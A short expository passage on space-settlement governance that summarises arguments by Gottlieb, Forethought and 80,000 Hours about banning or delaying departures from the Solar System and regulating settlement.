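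A ban on departure would be easy to enforce at first, while every computer still launches from Earth. Gottlieb argues that a ban would give up some safety, because separate settlements make it less likely that a single disaster reaches everyone, although he thinks they would offer little protection from a hostile AI. He adds that a temporary ban would sacrifice less than a permanent one, because settlement could wait for better technology. Forethought's proposal amounts to a conditional ban, under which nobody leaves the Solar System without a nightwatchman, launches wait until people have agreed on its rules, and settlers lose their privacy.

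According to 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, countries are unlikely to agree on a long delay to space settlement, because companies want profits and governments fear that rivals will dominate space. The article suggests that deciding in advance how to settle property disputes and restrict weapons is more promising. A country that banned departures on its own would forgo settlements and still have to face any society that allowed departures.
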